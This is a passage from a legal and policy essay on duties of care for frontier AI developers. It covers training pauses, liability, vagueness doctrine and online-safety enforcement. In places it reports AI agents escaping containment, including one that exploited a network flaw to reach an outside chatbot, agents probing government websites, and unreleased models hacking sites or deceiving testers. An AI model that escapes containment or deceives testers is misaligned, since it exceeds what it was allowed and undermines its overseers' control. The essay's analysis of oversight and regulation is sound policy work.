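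A developer's own framework is better evidence of what that developer thought. If the developer promised a safeguard and then left it out, prosecutors could argue that its own experts considered the safeguard worth the cost. The company might reply that it had promised more than the law requires. The Indiana Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2002, when it ordered a new trial in the case of a woman who slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store. The trial judge had told the jury it could treat the store's cleaning rules as evidence of what Wal-Mart thought ordinary care required. The Supreme Court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and that the law should encourage this.

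OpenAI seems to have had this distinction in mind. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal obligations, including those under California's law, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. A prosecutor enforcing the sample duty could still use both as evidence, because the test is what the company could reasonably have done.

### What one company's pause proves about the others

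OpenAI paused work on its strongest models twice in 2026, for different reasons. In August it suspended some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, committed it to pause. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while such a model is still in development.

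The second pause followed a containment failure on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in the training environment's network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

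The August pause is the better evidence against a rival, because a rival that had a model with similar abilities and no better protection faced much the same danger and could have made the same choice. The September pause is weaker evidence because it gave OpenAI time to investigate its own breach, and a company without a breach had nothing comparable to investigate. Together, the two pauses make it harder for any leading developer to argue that stopping for two weeks would ruin it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the second came within three months of the first.

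A permanent safeguard is easier to compare across companies. In October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how it now contains and monitors its models, and the Japanese report adds that the company calls offline training the responsible approach. Operators can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is in a similar position to the one towing line that had radios. Its example shows that the precaution exists and is practical for a large developer, so a rival would have to explain why it did without.

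The rival might have a good explanation. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A court should accept a different precaution if it works equally well, as section 17 allows, but it would want test results, not just the company's assurance.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the company should show by example that responsible practices are possible. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers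 intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

This delay is better evidence than OpenAI's September pause of what other companies could do, because no incident caused it, but it doesn't show that they had to do the same. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a rival would quote that to show how much a company loses by delaying. If a delay costs $100 million a month in permanently lost profit, as in the earlier example about testing, six weeks would cost about $150 million. Under a factor of ten, the law would require the delay only if it prevented at least $15 million of expected harm, or 1.5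 expected deaths at $10 million each.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm a six-week delay prevents. Eli Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a six-week delay would be manageable but would achieve little by itself, and a court would find it easier to require the security improvements Anthropic planned to make in that time than the delay itself.

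### Does this punish the careful?

Developers will object that if prosecutors can use every safeguard they adopt and every concern they publish as evidence against them, their safest course is to do what everyone else does and write nothing down. *Baker* gives this objection some support, since Courtaulds and Pretty Polly were liable from a date five years earlier than firms that had thought less about noise.

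An English judge, Baron Bramwell, took a similar view in a railway case of 1869. He thought it barbarous to treat a company's improvements after an accident as an admission of fault. He reasoned that "the world gets wiser as it gets older", which does not mean it was foolish before. In American federal courts, a claimant can't use a defendant's later improvements to prove negligence, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. So the families in the hospital case could not cite the safeguard the developer installed after the attack as proof of carelessness, but they could cite it if the developer claimed that nobody could have built it.

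The American rule doesn't cover precautions that a company took or promised before the accident, and courts generally don't apply it to improvements made by somebody else. Plaintiffs could therefore use one developer's safeguards as evidence against another. That seems fair, and it gives the careful company an advantage, because evidence of its precautions mostly raises the standard for its competitors. This resembles what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company lead others to adopt them. But a rich company could also adopt expensive measures of little value to burden a smaller rival. Courts can limit this by asking how much each measure reduces the risk.

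Ignorance would not protect a developer either, because Swanwick's test covers what an employer ought to know. California's law also requires large developers to publish a framework, but they can keep it vague, so the objection still partly holds. A legislature could weaken the objection further by stating that a published commitment is evidence of what was practicable but does not by itself set the legal standard.

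A court should also give companies time to catch up with a rival's new precaution. Mustill listed what a careful employer had to do before handing out ear protectors, such as finding a suitable type, weighing its drawbacks, persuading the workforce and trying it out. The Supreme Court allowed two years for this in *Baker*, where the Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months. Two years is a long time in AI, and a period of months seems more realistic. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and by late October the company had cut off internet access for frontier training.

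### Protection through certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more direct way to reward careful developers. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would in return be protected from claims for damages when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete over cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and suggests that an intermediary could let rivals share safety research that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging directly.

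The plan would give developers certainty before an accident, whereas employers got it from *Baker* only after years of litigation. It might also attract companies that would fight a compulsory law. The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Even an honest certifier can miss the main danger, as the auditors at Whakaari did.

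Dario Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that they should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed. Amodei's position is somewhat more credible because it goes against Anthropic's financial interest, although a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may expect to lose fewer cases.

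Kierans and colleagues are more sympathetic to limits on liability. They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped American nuclear operators' liability for radiation accidents at the insurance available, and think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certification. Victims still receive some compensation under a cap, whereas Ball's protection would leave the hospital patients' families to sue the criminals, whom they might never find.

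A better compromise would be to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. Families could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer hid something from the certifier or learned of a danger the certifier never examined. Most honest developers would still win early, and a company that knew its certificate was inadequate could no longer rely on it.

### The hospital case

Suppose no code covered the developer's model and none of its rivals had bought a similar safeguard. The developer would say it had met the industry standard. In a British prosecution this would be weak evidence. In *EGS*, suppliers commonly put the gate's button in that place, but this did not defeat the charge. A newly released model also has no long record of safe use. The developer would still have to prove that the safeguard's $20 million cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

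If one rival had installed such a safeguard for $15 million, the developer could no longer say that the technology was unproven or unaffordable. It could still argue that its model was less dangerous or that its other defences worked just as well. Without such an argument, the rival's purchase would probably establish that the safeguard was available, and the court would only have to weigh its cost against the risk.

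An official code that did not mention the safeguard would help the developer much more. If its tests had found nothing, the developer would resemble the average employers in *Baker* and would probably win. But mixed results are new facts about its own model, and on either Lord Mance's or Lord Dyson's view, such facts can oblige a company to go beyond the code. The two years that the employers received would not help the developer, because their factories were already running, whereas it could have held back the model until it had dealt with the results.

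A law modelled on section 49 would change that outcome. The developer would count as complying if it had taken all the measures in the code, even though it knew something the code's drafters did not. Ball's certificate would stop the families' claim for damages, but his proposal covers only civil claims, so the government could still prosecute under the sample duty. A legislature could make either protection depend on the developer promptly reporting worrying test results to the regulator or certifier. In the hospital case, officials would then have learned about the mixed results before the release.

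## Whether a duty can be too vague to enforce

An official code tells developers in advance what the regulator expects. Without one, the developer in the hospital case could argue that nobody had told it the law required a $20 million safeguard. This is a fair-notice argument, like Governor Hochul's objection to New York's original bill. American judges treat fair notice as a constitutional requirement and can refuse to enforce a law that fails to give it. They also worry that a vague law lets officials choose whom to punish.

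SeaWorld made this argument in the killer whale case, saying it had no notice under the General Duty Clause that it had to keep trainers away from the whales. The appeals court held that SeaWorld could have anticipated the requirement because it had already taken similar precautions after earlier incidents. A company's own records can therefore give it notice of a precaution that the statute doesn't mention.

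### Hotel passwords and a medical laboratory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The statute doesn't mention computers.

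Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards, leading to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC sued, alleging that Wyndham had failed to use firewalls and encryption properly. At one hotel, the username and password for a system made by Micros were both "micros". Wyndham replied that the FTC had never issued rules specifying the security it required.

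In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, unanimously let the case continue. It held that the notice requirement is "especially lax" for civil laws on economic activity, which fail only if they are "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all" (quoted in JD Supra's *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham*). Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute required, not of how the FTC interpreted it. Under the statute, companies had to compare the harm to consumers with the cost of better security, and the judges thought Wyndham should have seen the danger at least after the second attack. The FTC had also published a guide to data security and had already brought more than 50 cases over poor security, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Wyndham settled later that year.

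LabMD, a medical testing company in Georgia, had more success. In 2005 its billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed the personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file and told LabMD about it, hoping to be hired (National Law Review, *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*). The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, cancelled the order because it imposed an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

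The Eleventh Circuit considered what would happen if LabMD disobeyed the order. The FTC needs clear and convincing evidence to punish a company for breaking an order. Its expert might testify that a reasonable program includes a certain precaution, and LabMD's expert might disagree. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect add that precaution to the order after LabMD had allegedly broken it.

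The two rulings are compatible. *Wyndham* was about whether a general statute can apply to what a company has already done, and *LabMD* was about whether an order tells a company clearly enough what to do next. The Eleventh Circuit only assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair, so it did not decide whether the statute gave fair notice. A legislature could therefore write the sample duty in general terms, but an American regulator that enforced it through orders would have to name the safeguards it wanted. The FTC began to write more specific security orders after it lost to LabMD.

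### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using the same general power to investigate two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) linked the inquiry to incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

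These demands are for gathering evidence and are not accusations of lawbreaking. But they show that an agency can investigate frontier AI safety under a general consumer law, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI statute.

The FTC could bring a deception case more easily than an unfairness case. If a company advertised a safeguard it did not use, it would be judged by its own words and could hardly call the standard vague. An unfairness case would depend on harm to consumers, which is hard to show when a model in testing attacks a website and no customer loses anything. Developers would also have a better fair-notice argument than Wyndham did, because the FTC has no comparable record of cases about containing AI models.

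Even if the FTC won, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can issue an order and seek fines if the company breaks it, so *LabMD* would matter a great deal. A national company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and both developers could probably choose the Eleventh. An order to maintain "reasonable" safeguards would be at risk there. An order to cut off internet access during training, or to check every action a model takes outside its test environment, would be much more likely to survive.

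### Children's design codes

Recent disputes over vagueness have mostly been about children's safety online. Several states have passed design codes that require online services to protect children, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, has sued to block the codes. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that most of these challenges rely on the arguments that the codes restrict speech and that terms such as "well-being" don't give fair notice.

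California's code of 2022 has been to the federal appeals court in San Francisco twice. In 2024 the judges blocked, on free-speech grounds, a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. They lifted most of the lower court's order against the code and sent the case back. NetChoice then won a second order blocking the whole code, and California appealed again. The same judges decided that appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), on 12 March. The two rulings leave the code as follows:

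| Part of the code | Argument the court considered | Did the court block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce the risk that children see harmful material | Free speech | Yes, in 2024 |
| Don't use a child's data in "materially detrimental" ways, or in certain other ways unless this is in children's "best interests" | Vagueness | Yes, in 2026 |
| Don't use manipulative designs to lead children into "materially detrimental" actions | Vagueness | Yes, in 2026 |
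| Estimate users' ages, or give everyone a child's privacy protections | Free speech | No, but the lower court must reconsider |
| Definition of the services that the code covers | Free speech | No, but the lower court must reconsider |

California argued that "materially detrimental" had a plain meaning and gave sexual exploitation as an example. The judges thought that example was too easy, and asked whether the phrase also covered sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users might also be liable if a single child suffered a harm that an official considered material. The code covered only harm a company knew of or had reason to know of, but that limit didn't help because it was still unclear which harms counted.

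The state borrowed its other phrase, "best interests", from family law. A family judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts about that child. The Ninth Circuit did not think a company could apply it in advance to every child who might use a website.

NetChoice did worse on free speech because it had challenged the code as a whole, so it had to show how the code affected every kind of service it covered, possibly including ride-hailing and ticket sales as well as social media. These are rulings on temporary injunctions, and the case has gone back to the lower court. NetChoice emphasizes that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the code, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks on two California laws.

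Maryland's code, which also uses the phrase "best interests", has stayed in force while NetChoice's suit against it continues. In July 2026 the judge let NetChoice add a claim about interstate commerce but did not decide whether the code was constitutional (MLex, *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge*, 2026). In November NetChoice sued Vermont, whose code takes effect in January 2027. NetChoice objects that Vermont requires "proportionate" age checks without defining them or protecting companies that choose one method over another (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026).

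South Carolina's law is the most relevant of these to AI because it requires online services to take "reasonable care" to prevent harms to minors, such as compulsive use. NetChoice calls these harms vaguely defined in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The privacy group EPIC points out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the newer codes in South Carolina, Vermont and Nebraska avoid the terms that made parts of California's fail in court. American judges have applied the reasonable care standard for more than a century, so the list of harms is probably the weaker part of South Carolina's duty.

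### Why the argument is weaker outside America

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, however vague it is, but they can declare that it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people under laws that were not clear enough when they acted. Two hospital doctors were convicted of manslaughter after a patient died of an infection they had failed to treat. In 2004 they argued on appeal that the offence, gross negligence manslaughter, was too uncertain. The Court of Appeal rejected this, although the jury had to decide for itself whether the doctors' negligence was bad enough to be a crime.

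In safety prosecutions, British judges reduce uncertainty mainly by excluding trivial and fanciful risks and by expecting prosecutors to give particulars of what the company did wrong, as *Chargot* requires when nobody has been hurt. Particulars make the trial fair, but they come too late to give fair notice in the American sense, because a developer that learns from the charge which safeguard it should have adopted has already released the model. Advance notice has to come from codes, guidance and earlier cases, so the absence of an AI code would matter in Britain too.

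The European Court of Human Rights expects less certainty from laws that regulate professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French courts classed as medicines, which only pharmacists could sell. The manager lost even though the definition was broad and French courts had disagreed about it, because people in business can be expected to take special care, and legal advice if necessary, to assess the risks of their work. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2008, when shipping companies complained that a directive on pollution punished "serious negligence" without defining it. The judges upheld the directive because negligence was already a familiar idea in the member states' law.

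In Canada a law is too vague only if it doesn't give enough guidance for a legal debate about its meaning. Canadian Pacific set fire to dead grass beside its railway line in Ontario, and the smoke bothered people living nearby. The railway argued that Ontario's ban on pollution that impaired the environment "for any use that can be made of it" was too vague. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law. It accepted that legislators need broad words to protect the environment, and read the ban as excluding trivial harm.

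### The best case that an AI duty is too vague

An American developer would have a better chance. Suppose Congress enacted the sample duty with criminal penalties and no guidance. The developer's lawyers could argue as follows:

1. A criminal law must tell people in advance what it forbids, and must give officials a standard to apply.
2. The sample duty doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts as a risk, or how much a developer must spend to prevent it.
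3. In other industries, accident records, codes and common practice answer those questions, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes and few settled practices.
4. Experts disagree so much about the chance of a catastrophe that two careful developers could read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.
5. An official could therefore prosecute whichever developer the government disliked.

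A developer challenging such a duty would rely on *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. The developer would argue that a jury deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe has to do much the same.

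*Johnson* gives limited support to a vagueness challenge against such a duty. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, did not doubt that a law could apply a substantial-risk standard to someone's actual conduct. A jury in an AI case would consider a particular model, its test results and its safeguards. *Johnson* is more relevant when the alleged danger is that a model will escape human control and kill people, because the jury would have to imagine much of how that would happen.

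The fourth premise also rests on a confusion between uncertainty about the law and uncertainty about the facts. Scalia wrote in an earlier case that a law is vague when nobody can tell which fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. Whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack is a factual question, even if experts disagree about the answer. But this reply doesn't work for gross disproportion, because even a court that knew every probability exactly would have to decide whether a developer can refuse a precaution that costs three times its benefit, or only one that costs ten times.

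Courts expect more of businesses than of ordinary people, since a business can plan, hire lawyers and ask the regulator what a law means. Frontier developers can do all of this, and they know more than anyone else about the danger. But expertise doesn't help a company apply a standard that has no content. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon and Google, won its vagueness challenge to the phrase "materially detrimental" even though those companies have excellent lawyers.

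**Guidance.** A code issued before the model's release would largely defeat the third premise. The FTC's guide and its earlier cases did something similar for data security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could also answer each one's questions individually, which it couldn't do for a million employers. The developer in the hospital case could have sent in its mixed results and asked whether it needed the safeguard. But guidance can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, and it may not save a criminal law that is hopelessly vague by itself.

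*Wyndham* shows that the vagueness test is much easier to pass for a civil law on economic activity. If legislators made the duty civil, they would give up the threat of prison, but the law would be much more likely to survive in court. Very large fines might reduce this advantage. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in 2018 that some civil laws impose harsher penalties than many criminal ones and deserve the same scrutiny, though most of the Court has not adopted that view.

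The state AI laws define harm narrowly enough to exclude hurt feelings, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A similar definition would answer the most damaging objection in *Bonta*, but it would not settle how likely the incident must be. A legislature could add a probability, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, but this would be less precise than it looked because a developer could nearly always find an expert whose estimate fell just below it.

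With all four features, the duty would probably survive a challenge to the whole law. If it were a crime with no guidance and no definition of catastrophe, it would be at serious risk of being struck down. A developer could also argue that the duty was too vague as applied to its own case. The developer in the hospital case would struggle to do so, because it had identified the safeguard, priced it and seen test results that suggested a need for it. A developer that had clean test results and had never heard of the safeguard would have a much stronger claim.

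### Whether a safety duty regulates speech

Language models produce text, so developers will also argue that a duty governing model design restricts speech. If a court agreed, it would examine the law's purpose more closely and apply the vagueness test more strictly. The *Bonta* judges treated the speech and vagueness arguments separately, but noted that a law affecting speech must be especially clear so that people aren't afraid to say things it allows.

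Courts have not settled how much of an AI system's design is speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a California judge has again refused to block a state law on personalized feeds for children, telling the platforms that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech.

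Much would depend on which safeguard the government required. Protecting a model's weights from thieves, or stopping an agent from breaking into other computers, has little to do with expression. A requirement to refuse questions about making nerve gas targets the content of the answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary. Preventing mass murder is plainly such a purpose. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful activities, and such advice is further from violence than a recipe for nerve gas. A rule that made models refuse most chemistry questions would be harder to defend.

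A case over a ban on publishing model weights would be harder to decide. Like the DVD program, the weights let a computer carry out tasks, but researchers also publish them to share what they have learned. A government would do better to rely on evidence of what a particular model can do than on a general fear of open release.

Disclosure rules may be more vulnerable to this objection than a general duty, because a duty to keep a model from helping with an attack doesn't force the developer to say anything. The requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 made companies state their own views on whether their services might harm children. The state AI laws also make developers publish risk assessments, but these concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Courts are also usually more lenient about requirements to disclose facts about a product.

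## How regulators have applied duties of care to online services

Britain, the European Union and Australia already enforce open-ended duties against companies whose products are mostly speech and software. Up to the end of 2025, the EU mostly punished companies for ignoring questions, assessing risks badly or hiding information, and seldom for failing to prevent harm. A sceptic about the sample duty might say the same of all these regulators, but that description never fitted Britain's fines well, and it doesn't fit the EU's largest fine of 2026.

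### From risk assessment to fine in Britain

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires a service to start with a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that its users will come across illegal content, such as terrorist material. A service can break this duty even if nothing illegal appears on it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them. It must then take proportionate measures against those risks. A service that follows the codes of the communications regulator, Ofcom, meets this requirement.

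Ofcom took more than a year to turn the Online Safety Act's general duties into measures. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and Ofcom published its first codes in December 2024. The duties on illegal content began in March 2025 and those protecting children in July (SCL, *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*, 2025). Ofcom has kept adding measures. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026), and in November it announced stricter rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

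The Act is more specific about pornography. Sites must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. They can choose methods such as a face scan or a credit card check, but asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. This requirement resembles the old factory rule about fencing machinery more than a duty of care.

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, according to a letter from its head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). The table covers ten of those providers and about £6.7 million of the fines.

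| Duty breached | Fines | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography | 8579 LLC £1.35 million; AVS £1 million; Kick Online Entertainment £800,000; a provider fined in September 2026 £700,000; Fapello's operator £630,000; Youngtek £600,000 (partly for unanswered requests); Itai £50,000 | £5.13 million | The provider fined in September introduced checks; Itai blocked British visitors |
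| Protecting users from illegal content | A suicide forum £950,000 | £950,000 | Ofcom ordered the forum to comply |
| Risk assessment, terms of service and age checks together | 4chan £520,000 | £520,000 | 4chan rejects Ofcom's authority and has sued it in an American court |
| Answering Ofcom's requests for information | AVS £50,000; the provider fined in September £30,000; 4chan £20,000; Im.ge £20,000 | £120,000 | Ofcom added a daily penalty for 4chan |

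Missing age checks account for about three-quarters of the total value of Ofcom's fines, and separate fines for unanswered questions account for less than 2 per cent. However, at least five of the ten providers had ignored a formal request. One of them was AVS, which runs 18 adult websites, according to *UK's Ofcom imposes first £1mn Online Safety Act fine*. Im.ge was fined only for ignoring a request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Im.ge GBP 20’000 for non-compliance*.

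But Ofcom can also impose an age-check fine without proving harm. It only has to show that the site lacked a precaution the law names, not that any child saw harmful content. The law firm Slaughter and May contrasts Itai's £50,000 fine with the far larger ones on AVS and Kick, and quotes Ofcom's view that exposing children to harmful content may justify a higher penalty, depending on the case.

The suicide forum is the best British example of a fine for failing to protect people. The press had linked it to dozens of deaths by April 2025, when Ofcom made it the subject of its first investigation under the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications imposed GBP 950'000 penalty against suicide discussion forum* dates the decision to 13 May 2026 and describes the failures as ongoing. The case took 13 months, even though the site was small and the danger obvious. The message board 4chan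 failed at every stage, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* lists an inadequate assessment of illegal content, deficient terms of service and a lack of age checks.

Griffiths reported that only two of the fined companies had paid, and that their fines totalled £135,000. Ofcom had concentrated on small, mostly overseas services that posed particular risks, some of which had chosen where to incorporate to avoid enforcement. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), the regulator often closes a case when the provider leaves the British market.

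Fines are also an incomplete measure of what the Act has achieved, because a successful duty may produce few penalties. Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 companies, and GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold* describes how it uses guidance, warning letters and audits before opening a formal case. Several file-sharing services began scanning automatically for child abuse images after Ofcom approached them. In June Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) credited major platforms with important progress on protecting children, though this is the regulator's opinion of its own work.

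### Wikipedia and chatbots

The largest services have extra duties under the Act. Regulations made in 2025 put a service in this group, called Category 1, if it recommends content and has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain. The threshold is 7 million if users can also forward or share content. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, feared that the definition would include Wikipedia. The site would then have to offer users identity checks and let them filter out unverified users. Wikimedia said this would make vandalism harder to correct and endanger volunteer editors who need anonymity.

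Mr Justice Johnson dismissed Wikimedia's claim in August 2025. He held that the minister had made the regulations lawfully, but added that his ruling was not a "green light" for a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1. If Ofcom decided that it did, and the duties proved unworkable, the minister might have to change the regulations, and Wikimedia could return to court.

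AI laws that select models by computing power could have the same problem. A developer that thought a threshold covered the wrong models might have to wait until the regulator applied it before bringing a challenge. An encyclopedia can keep running while it waits, but the delay would be harder for a company about to release a model.

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services where people see each other's posts. Ofcom says it covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that meets none of these conditions is outside the Act, whatever it tells its users. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after its chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people. Ofcom could investigate because the images spread on X, not because Grok had made them. In October Ofcom (2026)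 published an update on the case and announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content.

In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even with that extension, the duties would fit the hospital case badly, because the criminals would have asked for help in private and the people harmed by the answers would never have used the service.

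### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to the sample duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to the risks the company found. Examples include changing the design of the service or its recommendation system. Companies must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. Rijo (2026) stresses in *Explaining systemic risk* that systemic risks arise from how companies build their services and how people use them.

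The European Commission enforces both Articles. According to Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, it requests information, opens a formal investigation, issues preliminary findings and then makes a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can still answer.

The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was not for breaching either Article. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users because anyone could buy one, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The investigation, which began two years earlier, also covered illegal content and manipulation, but the Commission left those issues undecided. In January 2026 it began investigating Grok and X's recommendation systems.

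Two fines and five sets of preliminary findings since then have concerned systemic risks:

| Date (2026) | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, such as infinite scroll and autoplay | Preliminary |
| 26 March | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos | Children's access to pornography | Preliminary |
| 29 April | Meta | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary |
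| 28 May | Temu | Illegal products: risk assessment only | Fine of €200 million |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| 20 July | AliExpress | Illegal products: assessment and measures | Fine of €550 million |
| 3 December | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary |

The European Commission's list of its cases also records preliminary findings against TikTok in July and November. The July findings concern minors' public accounts and apply the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, which fall under a different Article (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

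Temu, an online marketplace, is the sceptic's best case. In July 2025 the European Commission based its accusation against Temu on the duty to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate risks (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The final decision punished only the risk assessment, although the Commission had good evidence of danger to customers. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that an independent testing organisation bought goods from the site as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or parts that could choke a child. The Commission used these results to prove that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk by relying on general information about online shopping.

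In the AliExpress case the Commission went further and punished inadequate precautions. According to the full press release, reproduced by the European Documentation Centre in Almería, illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and shops kept trading after AliExpress had sanctioned them. Sellers avoided safety checks by putting goods in the wrong category, and AliExpress had too few staff to notice. The company also overestimated how well its detection system worked, partly because its only numerical measure did not capture whether banned goods reappeared.

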